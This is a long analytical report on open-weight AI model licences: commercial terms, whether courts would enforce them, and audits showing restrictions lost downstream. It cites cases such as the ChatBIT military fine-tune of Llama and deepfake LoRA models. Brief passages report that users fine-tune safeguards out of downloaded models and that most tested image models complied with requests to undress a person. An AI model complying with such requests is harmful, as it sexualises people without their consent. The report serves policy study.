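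According to leaked notes from a meeting with investors, cited by 周一笑, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that DeepSeek set prices to recover its costs within ten months and that third parties couldn't match its costs. He also thought few companies had the ability and the will to organise such an efficient deployment. If he is right, DeepSeek doesn't need a licence clause to protect its service. But DeepSeek's price rise since then has given other hosts much more room to undercut it, as 周一笑 points out.

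Z.ai also earns money by installing models on customers' own premises, which brought in almost three quarters of its 2025 revenue (534 million of 724 million yuan). These customers pay for installation and support, which a free download doesn't include. Z.ai's hosted service has also been growing. Usage rose by 400 percent in the first quarter of 2026, even though the company raised API prices by 83 percent. A developer can therefore release weights under the MIT license and still expand a paid service. The rise in usage is weak evidence of how customers respond to higher prices, because demand for coding models was growing quickly anyway.

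Alibaba kept the Apache 2.0 license for Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for many companies to run themselves, and put revenue terms on the far larger Max version. The small model attracts developers who may later pay for a bigger one or rent computing power from Alibaba's cloud.

Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so it can profit from a popular model whichever company hosts it. Many of its earlier models carried a licence that Nvidia had written itself. In May 2026 it announced that future models in its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron families would use OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation had introduced the year before. OpenMDW covers weights, code, documentation and data in one text, and version 1.1 also deals explicitly with outputs.

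*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), published on the licence's own website, counts 48 groups of models under OpenMDW from 12 groups of publishers by the end of August. Nvidia accounts for 30 of them. The other publishers include Arcee AI, which moved its Trinity models to OpenMDW, and Poolside, which uses it for coding models. The count comes from the licence's promoters, but the method is fairly strict. It excludes community conversions and requires evidence that the licence covers the weights themselves. Even so, OpenMDW has spread largely because Nvidia chose it, and a developer that switches to it from Apache 2.0 hasn't loosened its terms.

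Google and Meta loosened their restrictions by releasing Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Neither company depends on selling access to its open models.

### Why a rival's looser terms matter

Suppose a host charges $10 per million tokens for a model and spends $8 on chips, electricity and staff, leaving a $2 profit. If it then has to give the developer 30 percent of its revenue, it pays $3 and loses $1 per million tokens. To earn $2 again with the same costs, it has to charge about $14.29, because 70 percent of that is $10. In general, a revenue share of *s* multiplies the price the host needs by 1 / (1 − *s*), which is an increase of about 43 percent when *s* is 0.3.

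Another host can offer an equally good MIT-licensed model for $10. Customers would then have to pay 43 percent more for the restricted model. They may do so if it is clearly the best, but open-weight developers release new models every few months and a lead rarely lasts. According to 光锥智能, K3's price was already a problem by September, and Moonshot responded with K2.8 Preview, which has nearly K3's capability at half the price.

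Switching between models is also easy. Microsoft sells Kimi K3.1 Pro on a platform that also offers models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, MiniMax and Qwen, and it encourages developers to compare them on their own tasks. A company whose software uses one of these models can often try another in an afternoon.

Restrictions create legal work even when nobody pays a fee. Lawyers have to read a custom licence and decide whether a product counts as "model as a service", whereas they probably approved the MIT licence years ago. This seems to have put pressure on MiniMax, which replaced M2.7's blanket ban on unauthorised commercial use with a $20 million threshold in M3 after two months of complaints.

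A required contract also creates a political risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, 凤凰网 reports. US officials accuse the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help build K3, which Moonshot denies. If a blacklist prevented American cloud providers from doing business with Moonshot, they couldn't sign the agreement the K3 licence requires. They might still be able to run an MIT-licensed model from a blacklisted company, because they could download it without signing a contract or paying.

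### Do more valuable models have stricter terms?

If developers restricted models simply because they were valuable, the most commercially successful companies would presumably have the strictest licences. Revenue is a crude measure of a model's value, but it doesn't show that pattern among four Chinese developers:

| Developer | Revenue reported by 晚点LatePost | Terms on a leading open-weight model, August 2026 |
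|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026 | GLM-5.3: MIT text, plus a review for hosts in groups earning over $10 billion |
| MiniMax | About 786 million yuan in the first half of 2026 | M3: permission if the products using it earn over $20 million a year |
| DeepSeek | About 475 million yuan from January to July 2026 | V4-Pro: MIT |
| Moonshot | Annual recurring revenue above $300 million in mid-June | K3: agreement for hosts in groups earning over $20 million |

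Z.ai had the highest half-year revenue and used much lighter terms than MiniMax. Moonshot's figures aren't directly comparable, since companies use "ARR" both for recurring subscriptions and for recent revenue of any kind projected over a year. But Z.ai reported ARR of $1.6 billion in August and MiniMax more than $800 million, so Moonshot's strict terms don't reflect unusually high sales. Plans for a stock market listing don't explain the difference in terms either, because investors widely expect DeepSeek to list in 2027 as well.

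The idea works better when comparing models from the same developer. Alibaba restricted Qwen3.8-Max but not the 27B model, and Mistral restricted Devstral 2 but not Devstral Small 2. However, Alibaba's strictest hosting terms apply to Flash-Next, which is only an experimental preview. Alibaba may have wanted to protect its next-generation architecture, but it hasn't given that reason.

What a developer sells is a better guide to the restrictions it imposes. Moonshot sells access to K3 but doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone, and it asks companies that serve the model for a share of what they earn from it. DeepSeek also sells access but believes it can do so more cheaply than anyone else. Z.ai earned most of its 2025 revenue from installations, and Nvidia sells the hardware. Alibaba sells cloud services and AI work assistants, the two businesses its licences restrict.

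This explanation fits MiniMax poorly. The company sells consumer apps and API access, which doesn't explain why it banned unauthorised commercial use in April and allowed most of it in June. The internal disagreement Lee describes, and the two months of user complaints that followed, explain the change better.

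## Whether the terms bind in law

Moonshot can ask cloud companies for a share of their Kimi K3 revenue partly because its licence says large hosts need permission to sell the model, but a court might not enforce that requirement. A developer that sues over a broken term has two main options. It can claim that the user infringed a right the developer owns, usually copyright, or that the user broke a contract. The law must also offer a remedy for that particular breach.

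*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, finds serious problems with both routes in US law. Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers would struggle to enforce most terms on AI models, and that open-weight licences would be the hardest to enforce.

### Copyright in weights

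US copyright protects only works by human authors. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office advised that a person must have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements of authorship. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes the picture but the machine determines how it is drawn.

Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process starts from random numbers and adjusts billions of weights, so nobody picks the value of any one weight. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure that turns an input into an output.

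The best argument for copyright in weights is that US courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program somebody wrote, whereas no human text lies behind the weights. That difference is real, but engineers make far more choices in training a model than a user does in writing a prompt, and a court might find those choices creative enough for copyright protection. Chae and colleagues also think copyright in weights is unlikely, but note that there is no settled precedent.

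A developer could claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. US law protects a creative selection of material, but many developers collect whatever is available online and filter it automatically. They rarely own the material, and they would have to argue that the model contains its training data, which authors suing AI companies allege and the companies deny.

Copyright probably does protect the code released with a model. This helps the developer very little, because users can usually run the weights with other software.

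Meta has asserted copyright in LLaMA without testing the claim in court. After the LLaMA leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called "llama-dl" and most of the copies other users had made of it. In the notice, Meta stated that the copyright owner had not authorised the use. A website can act on such a notice without a court deciding whether the copyright exists. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up sending notices as copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

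### Databases, secrets and unfair competition

A 1996 European Union directive created a separate right in databases, and the United States has no equivalent. The EU right covers collections of independent items that people can access one by one. A single weight means nothing outside its model, so the right seems unlikely to cover weights.

Trade secret law is no better a basis for enforcing the terms, because weights that anyone may download and share are not secret. Meta would have had a stronger claim over the first LLaMA, at least against the person who leaked it, because it gave those weights only to approved researchers.

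Two US statutes are also unlikely to help. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes hacking, but since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling it has not covered people who break the rules of a system they may lawfully enter. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Someone who fine-tunes the safeguards out of a downloaded model already has the whole model, so Henderson and Lemley doubt that either statute applies. In 2024 the Copyright Office also took the view that getting around a model's safeguards does not violate the DMCA.

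Chinese law may offer developers more protection. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, which runs the Chinese version of TikTok, in a dispute over a model that turns photos and videos into cartoon-style characters. Douyin had trained the model on artists' drawings and matching real-life data. A rival, Yiruike, later offered a similar effect in its B612 app. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, and that Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

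The court protected the model under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not copyright law. It reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and earned income from it, and that Yiruike had breached the industry's business ethics by using the architecture and parameters without permission. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) calls the ruling the first in China to treat a model's structure and parameters as a protected competitive interest.

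That dispute was about a model inside an app, and the reports of it mention no licence. If a large Chinese host sold Kimi K3 without an agreement, Moonshot could argue that the host, like Yiruike, was profiting from a developer's investment without permission. The host could reply that Moonshot had published the weights and invited most people to use them. The ruling would be much less useful against someone who used a model to harass a neighbour, since that person isn't competing with the developer.

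### Who has agreed to the terms

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" agreements, in which the user has to click to accept the terms. They are much less willing to enforce "browsewrap" agreements, in which a site's owner posts terms somewhere on the site and treats any use of it as acceptance. A notice next to a sign-in button that continuing means accepting the terms falls between the two.

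Meta's gate for Llama is a clickwrap agreement, but users of an ungated model don't click to accept anything. In a 2024 case described by Henderson and Lemley, a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that the data company Bright Data had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram by collecting public posts. Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in, so the terms didn't bind it. Someone who downloads an ungated model could make a similar argument.

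Browsewrap terms usually fail because the user had no fair notice of them. This defence is weaker for a big company, and a cloud company whose lawyers have studied the K3 licence can't use it. Such a company could still argue that it never accepted Moonshot's offer, because it didn't need permission to use weights that nobody owns.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence and found that 95.8 percent lacked the full licence text. If copyright covers the weights, users of models without that text can't be sure exactly what permission they have.

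If copyright protects the weights, the user's agreement matters far less. According to Chae and colleagues, an open-source licence is a one-sided grant of permission that doesn't need the user's assent. A user who ignores the licence has no other right to copy the protected weights.

Copyright matters most when people get a model from a third party. As Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." If someone accepts Meta's terms, shrinks a Llama model and uploads it without the licence, Meta may have a contract claim against the uploader, but the people who download the new version haven't agreed to anything with Meta. A pass-on clause is supposed to prevent this by requiring the uploader to include the terms. If the uploader leaves them out and copyright doesn't protect the model, Meta can't enforce the terms against people who get the model from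 that copy.

Under Meta's Llama 4 licence, the section with the 700-million-user cap doesn't apply to anyone who receives the model from a licensee "as part of an integrated end user product".

| How the user got the weights | If US law protects weights by copyright | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked to accept the terms at a gate | Infringement or breach of contract, depending on the term | Breach of contract, unless copyright law displaces the claim |
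| Downloaded them from an ungated page with a licence file | Infringement if the user breaks a condition of the licence | A weak contract claim, stronger if the user knew the terms |
| Got a copy from someone who left out the licence | Infringement if nothing else permits the copying | Probably no contract claim against the recipient |

### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright protects the weights, a user who breaks the licence does not always infringe that copyright. Some terms are conditions, which limit the permission the licence gives. A user who breaks a condition is copying without permission, so the developer can sue for infringement. Other terms are promises, which lawyers call covenants. If the user breaks one, the permission continues and the developer can sue only for breach of contract.

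The leading US case on open-source software is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). A federal appeals court held that terms in an open-source licence were "enforceable copyright conditions", as quoted by Henderson and Lemley. This matters for free software because an owner who gives a program away may struggle to prove financial loss when someone removes a notice. A contract claim could therefore be worth almost nothing, whereas a copyright infringement claim can lead to an injunction, a court order to stop.

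Developers can't turn a promise into a condition just by labeling it a condition. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California required a connection between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The duty to include a notice with each copy has that connection, because copyright covers copying. Moonshot's rule for large hosts probably has it too, since a host must copy the weights onto its servers.

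A ban on medical advice is harder to connect to copyright, which doesn't control who may give advice. BigCode made compliance with all of its use restrictions a condition of its licence. Under the *MDY* test, a court could still treat many of those restrictions as promises rather than conditions.

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the distinction hardly matters. Meta can terminate a user's Llama licence, but that only withdraws a permission the user didn't need. The duty to delete the model afterwards would be another contractual promise.

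### When copyright law displaces a contract

US copyright law may also defeat the contract claim. Contracts come mainly under state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state claims that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because companies could otherwise use contracts to restrict what Congress left free for everyone. The Act's own limits also matter because, as *Contractual Override* (2025) points out, it makes the owner's exclusive rights "subject to" a series of exceptions, including fair use.

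Courts disagree about how far this goes. Henderson and Lemley contrast three rulings:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court based in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who agree to it. Many courts have followed this ruling, and under it copyright law almost never displaces a contract.
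- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court based in New York took the opposite approach. Genius, a website of song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was an attempt to control copying, which is copyright's job.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected X's claims against a company that collected and sold public posts. The judge wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system" through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

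The third ruling rests on a broader kind of preemption, which bars contract claims that would frustrate the purpose of copyright law. *ProCD* didn't address this kind of preemption, so even courts that follow *ProCD* might accept the argument. The California ruling is especially relevant to Llama because Meta's licence sends disputes to California's courts.

Bans on training rival models are the most vulnerable terms. The developer usually claims no ownership of the outputs but tries to control who may copy and learn from them, much as Genius did with the lyrics on its site. The bans may also conflict with competition law. Rules on naming derivatives and limits on copying are vulnerable too, because they cover the same acts as copyright law.

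Non-commercial terms have a better chance of being enforced. *ProCD* upheld one, and courts tend to uphold promises to pay, which would help Moonshot if a host agreed to pay for K3 and then refused. Henderson and Lemley think narrow restrictions on harmful use, such as a ban on impersonating real people, are the most likely to be enforced, because they protect privacy or safety and have little to do with copying.

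Licence drafters face an awkward trade-off. A duty to pass on notices works well as a copyright condition because it is closely tied to copying, but that also makes it easier for copyright law to displace it as a contract term. A ban on impersonation is a poor copyright condition and works fairly well as a contract term, though a contract term doesn't bind someone who got the model from a third party.

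### Replies to Henderson and Lemley

Henderson and Lemley mostly welcome the weakness of these terms. They find it hypocritical for developers to claim fair use when they train on the public's data but forbid others to train on their models' outputs. They are less comfortable with that weakness when the terms restrict harmful use, because a developer may be able to prohibit some hate speech or disinformation that the US Constitution stops the government from banning. But they would still rather have legislators than companies decide which uses of AI are unlawful.

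Supporters of use restrictions reply that a licence can work without a lawsuit. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) repeats the original argument for these licences, that corporate legal teams will ensure compliance. Henderson and Lemley later partly agreed. A company may follow a doubtful term to avoid an expensive case that it would probably win. Many people also feel bound by a contract that no court would enforce.

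This reply shows that terms can influence careful companies, but not that they are binding. That influence can also be harmful, as when a university abandons legitimate safety research because a licence forbids removing safeguards, while a criminal ignores the same clause. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding some problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

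Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, argue that users shouldn't ignore licences just because copyright in models is uncertain, because violations spread from a model to its derivatives and people often don't know everything a model was built from. This is a good practical reason to comply. If a court decided in 2028 that copyright covers weights, a company might have to trace and replace models it had built on for years.

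The stronger legal reply is that a contract can be enforceable without copyright. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) calls AI companies' use of contracts to control what others learn from their systems a "contractual workaround". Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms could bind a user who actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. Even the judge in the X case treated "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties" as a separate matter. Moonshot's negotiated agreements with hosts such as DigitalOcean are therefore much more likely to be enforceable than the public K3 licence. If a host signs one and then doesn't pay, Moonshot can sue under the agreement whether or not anyone owns the weights.

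A host that hasn't signed can weigh the risk of a lawsuit against the price Moonshot wants. The legal uncertainty should lower that price.

Other countries' laws could also lead to different results. The conflict between federal copyright and state contract law is specific to the United States, and the Beijing ruling protected a model without relying on copyright. But Henderson and Lemley cite legal scholars who have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law. A developer suing in Europe might avoid preemption but still have trouble proving that it owns rights in the weights.

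### The litigation record

No lawsuit over an open-weight model's licence was publicly known by December 2026. As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its use restrictions, even where the misuse was obvious. Some disputes may have ended privately, but no court is known to have ruled on whether these licences are legally binding.

Developers have had opportunities to enforce their terms. People have used modified versions of open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which Stable Diffusion's terms appear to forbid. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered this, under California's law against unfair business practices. The city didn't need to rely on a model's licence to sue, and no model developer had brought a similar case.

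Cases about other AI licences are only loosely comparable. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes a dispute in which the legal database company Fastcase accuses Alexi of using licensed data to train and run a competing research product. That data licence was specific to the two companies, so the case doesn't test terms offered to the public with a download. The complaint in *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) alleges that Meta trained AI models on Creative Commons-licensed 3D models without keeping the creators' attribution, so it concerns licences on training material, not on the AI models themselves.

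That case also suggests why a developer might hesitate to sue its own users. If Meta persuaded a court that its "Built with Llama" requirement is binding, people whose work it trained on could cite the ruling against it, and if it lost, it would have a precedent against its own licence. Henderson and Lemley think this dilemma discourages AI companies from suing, because many of them collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it.

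A legal threat carries less risk for the developer and can still work. By May 2026, Meta had sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, a small group that published modified Llama models. The group removed the models from all the repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that the specific legal claims were not fully public, so it is unclear whether Meta relied on copyright, the licence or its trademark. Whatever the claim, a small project has good reason to comply, since it would have to pay for a defence before learning whether Meta was right.

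## Whether the terms are followed after release

The Heretic group took down its modified Llama models after a single legal notice from Meta, so a licence term can change what people do even when it is unclear whether the term binds them. But Meta could send the notice only because the group had published its models openly. Most people who download a model publish nothing. They will follow a term if they know about it and are willing to. Otherwise, enforcing the term requires someone to notice the breach and act on it.

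### Whether the terms reach the user

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have run three audits tracking licences from Hugging Face to the applications that use its models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for conflicts between the licences of models and those of applications. In their "permissive-washing" audit of February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether models labelled as permissively licensed came with the texts those licences require. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) then traced chains from training dataset to model to application, looking for "licence laundering", in which a licence disappears or changes type along the way.

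The studies use much the same method. The team takes each model's licence label from Hugging Face and searches GitHub for programs that mention the model by name. It parses the code to confirm that the program loads the model, then runs a tool called ScanCode to find licences and copyright notices in the program's files.

| Audit | What the team examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Licence drift, 2025 | 362,424 links between a model and a GitHub project | 35.5 percent conflict with the model's licence |
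| Permissive-washing, 2026 | 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD | 95.8 percent lack the full licence text |
| Permissive-washing, 2026 | 2,104 links from models with complete notices to applications | 5.75 percent keep the model's copyright notice |
| Licence laundering, 2026 | 87,639 chains with a known licence at every stage | AI-specific licences survive 4.2 percent of steps from model to application |

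Keeping licence and copyright notices is the easiest duty to meet. In the permissive-washing audit, a model passed if its repository contained at least 90 percent of the licence's text and a copyright notice that identified an owner. Of the 4,077 models, 132 (3.2 percent) passed, compared with 74.2 percent of the GitHub applications. Different conventions on the two sites probably explain much of the gap. GitHub projects usually include a LICENSE file, while Hugging Face asks for a licence label in the model card, and most uploaders add only the label.

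A missing licence text isn't necessarily a breach, since a developer who owns a model can't break its own licence by forgetting to attach it. The problem arises when someone else shares a modified copy and has no notice to pass on. One of the models without a licence text was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a very popular model labelled Apache 2.0 that 907 applications in the audit depended on.

The figure of under 6 percent for applications covers only those built on the few models that had a proper notice to keep. To pass, an application had to reproduce the copyright notice word for word, apart from punctuation and capital letters, so crediting the model in other words did not count.

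Use restrictions disappear even more often. In 85 percent of the conflicts in the 2025 audit, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of applications kept the AI-specific type of licence. The laundering audit's figure is higher, at 4.2 percent, but its sample includes only models that declare their training data.

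### Why these figures are not breach rates

Jewitt and colleagues describe the 35.5 percent as violations. That is doubtful, because many of these applications probably contain no copy of the model. A typical program has a line of code that names the model and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when somebody runs the program. The programmer has published code under the MIT license without distributing the weights, so duties that apply to copies of the model may not apply to the program.

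The result also depends heavily on the team's own rules for what counts as a conflict, one of which requires an application to carry the original terms of any model with an AI-specific licence. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, the share of conflicting links falls from 35.5 to 3.2 percent. Jewitt and colleagues object, fairly, that the Commission's rules are for conventional software and can't be used to detect a broken OpenRAIL clause. But that means most of the 35.5 percent depends on one interpretation of what such clauses require of a program that only names the model.

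In the same data, 91.9 percent of the licences on applications built on permissively licensed models were permissive, compared with 91.1 percent across all applications. The model's licence therefore made almost no difference to the licence the programmer chose, which is about what we would expect if no programmer had checked it. This supports the team's broader conclusion that application developers ignore model licences, even if many of them have not violated any terms.

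The licence terms often fail to reach the person who runs a program built on an open-weight model. The weights download automatically, and the user may never visit the model's page. For example, the GitHub project ai-gradio uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which is licensed for non-commercial use only. The project declares no licence, so a business will find no warning in it that the model can't be used commercially.

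Gates help because at least one person has to accept the conditions before a program can download the model. In the laundering audit, Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need compliance to add a gate or a contract, because a label alone isn't enough. This advice is sound for official copies, but not for the ungated conversions that many people download instead.

### How StarCoder's restrictions get lost

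StarCoder is BigCode's 15.5-billion-parameter model for writing code, released under an OpenRAIL licence with a pass-on clause. Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications that used StarCoder and had an identifiable licence, and 314 of them had dropped StarCoder's AI-specific licence.

Those are applications, and many may only load the official model. A mislabelled derivative does more damage. Suppose a programmer fine-tunes StarCoder and uploads the result tagged "apache-2.0". The programmer has no right to use that licence, but Hugging Face displays the tag anyway, and the model appears in searches filtered for Apache models.

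If a model derived from StarCoder is tagged Apache, the next developer sees a licence that their company's lawyers approved years ago and builds a product on the model. That developer can break BigCode's restrictions without knowing they exist. Anyone who quantizes the model and uploads it again will probably copy the Apache tag too. By then, the only record that it came from StarCoder may be a line in someone else's model card.

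RedMonk found models trained using Llama that did not follow its licence terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compares parent models with their fine-tuned descendants across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It finds that licences tend to drift from restrictive, commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones, whereas pass-on clauses should keep the original restrictions in place.

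A changed license tag suggests a breach but doesn't prove one, because an uploader might have applied an Apache tag and still kept the restrictions in the model card. The tag would still mislead people who didn't read the card.

Hugging Face could catch many of these cases by comparing each model's tags with its parent's. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display the upstream licence beside the downstream one and warn when they conflict. This would take little effort and would help developers who want to comply. However, in the permissive-washing audit, only 29.6 percent of models on Hugging Face named a parent. Some of the others have no parent, but an uploader can hide one by leaving the field blank.

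### Whether anyone notices a breach

McDuff and colleagues support licences with use restrictions, but they concede in a 2025 paper that tools for tracking adherence to the restrictions are "severely lacking". Software companies look for licence breaches by scanning code automatically, reviewing it by hand and relying on reports from the public. A scan can detect a restricted model inside a product, but not what people use the product for.

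McDuff and colleagues suggest two technical aids. A fingerprint is a hidden pattern of behaviour that lets a developer recognise its own model, and a watermark is a statistical pattern in the outputs. Either could help establish which model someone used, but neither would settle most questions about how they used it. For example, two hospitals might run the same watermarked model to rank patients by urgency, with a nurse checking every suggestion in one and nobody checking them in the other. The watermark would be identical in both, so it could not show whether anyone checked the suggestions, which is the difference that matters under the licence.

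Large developers may be able to pay people to look for misuse, but the academics and small groups who wrote many of the licences in McDuff and colleagues' sample mostly can't. Their paper proposes a public place to report violations, modelled on the forums where programmers discuss open-source licences. That could work for mislabelled models, which anyone can see, but it would do little about private misuse unless an employee or a victim came forward.

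McDuff and colleagues also expect that developers who can't track how their models are used may try to make them perform badly in forbidden areas. This would remove the need to detect violations, but a user with the weights can often restore an ability by fine-tuning.

### The Chinese military researchers

The best-known breach of a use restriction became public because the people responsible published a paper about it. The June 2024 paper, by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, described a chatbot called ChatBIT. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. According to a Reuters story in The Japan Times (2024), the researchers built ChatBIT on an older 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

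The Chinese military fine-tuned a Meta AI model on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use of its models.

Few breaches will be as easy to establish as this one, because Meta's policy explicitly banned military use and the researchers disclosed their employers and the base model. Even so, Reuters did not report it until 1 November, more than four months after the paper appeared. A military unit that used Llama without publishing anything would probably have escaped notice.

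Meta could terminate the licence, but it couldn't check whether the researchers deleted the model. Asked whether the United States could keep China away from such technology, William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters, "No, I don't see how you can" (reprinted in Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). In a commentary on ChatBIT, RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, likewise says that Meta prohibits military applications but struggles to enforce the ban.

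The case is limited evidence of harm. ChatBIT was a research project with potential military applications, and the reports don't establish that any unit used it in operations. The researchers could also have chosen another model. The ban did let Meta say that it had not authorised the work, which was useful to an American company under political pressure. In the same month, Meta made its exception for US national security agencies.

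### Deepfake models

Restrictions on image generators apply to far more people than the six named people involved in ChatBIT. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted downloadable models made to produce images of particular real people. Most were adapters made with LoRA, a technique that needs as few as 20 pictures of a person.

The first part of the study covered Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with a combined 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

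In the second part, the researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two base models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 were for making images of identifiable people, and 96 percent of these targeted women. Many descriptions on Civitai hinted at sexual use. None of the model cards they examined on Hugging Face mentioned the subject's consent.

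Hawkins and colleagues compared the models with the hosting sites' rules, not with the licences of Stable Diffusion and Flux, so their study does not count licence breaches. Stable Diffusion's original licence forbids harassment, and a person who uses an adapter to make humiliating pictures of a classmate has very likely broken it. The person who uploaded the adapter may not have, if the licence allows derivatives and the upload included the required terms. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they measured how available these tools were and could not see what people did with them.

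Still, the numbers are evidence against the idea that a list of forbidden uses keeps such misuse rare. Stable Diffusion's restrictions had been public since August 2022, yet a large, open trade in tools suited to breaking them developed. Some uploaders told users not to make or publish explicit images, which may be weak evidence of a norm, but they described no filter or other measure to enforce the instruction.

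The uploaders were much easier to find than the users. Only 2,804 accounts had posted the celebrity models, and one account had posted 975 of them. A site could remove a large part of the supply by banning its most active uploaders, but this would not remove copies already on people's computers.

### What hosting sites remove, and why

Hugging Face has its own content policy, which applies regardless of a model's licence. Hawkins and colleagues quote its ban on "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented" and a separate ban on sexual content made without consent. Civitai's rules at the time were looser. They banned suggestive pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models that could make such pictures after being downloaded.

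Civitai later banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where the written policy was already stricter. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that when a journalist sent Hugging Face links to some offending models in July 2025, the company removed only some of them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found the same uneven enforcement against models marketed for cyberattacks.

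Hugging Face hosts Spaces, web applications that let a visitor use a model in a browser. The operator can filter every picture before the visitor sees it, so the difficulty of controlling downloads does not explain a lack of moderation there. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of output moderation in 3 percent of the popular image-editing Spaces it audited. It also tested the models behind the nine most prominent Spaces with a request to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied.

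AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces. Of the requests it monitored, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those, or about 61 percent of all requests, were attempts to undress or sexualise a person. The sample covers only image editing, so it does not show how people use language models. Two days after the report came out, a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised the findings with Hugging Face.

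Sites can do better when they check models before or soon after upload. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing between five and ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either site for making photorealistic images of minors. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will produce non-consensual intimate images, so a site could run a similar check for intimate images of adults.

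No such procedure exists for a breach of a model's licence. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a repository picks an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or "other", and the report then opens a public discussion. A developer could use the "legal issue" option to complain about a missing licence, but a woman who has found a model that generates her likeness may not want to explain the problem in public.

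Developers can also send a copyright notice. ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process* sets out the steps at Hugging Face:

1. The rights holder emails a request to remove the infringing material.
2. If Hugging Face removes it, the uploader can send a counter-notice.
3. The rights holder then has 14 US business days to start legal action.
4. If it doesn't, Hugging Face may restore the material.

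Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives. The procedure works well for developers when the uploader complies, but if the uploader contests the notice, the developer may have to sue, even though it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights.

Licences could give hosting sites a reason to remove harmful models, as supporters of use restrictions say, but the sites in these cases had other reasons. Hugging Face could rely on its content policy, and Civitai acted because companies that handle its payments objected. A licence might still be useful on a site with no rule of its own on the subject, although such a site seems unlikely to enforce the licence's restrictions.

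### Companies with lawyers

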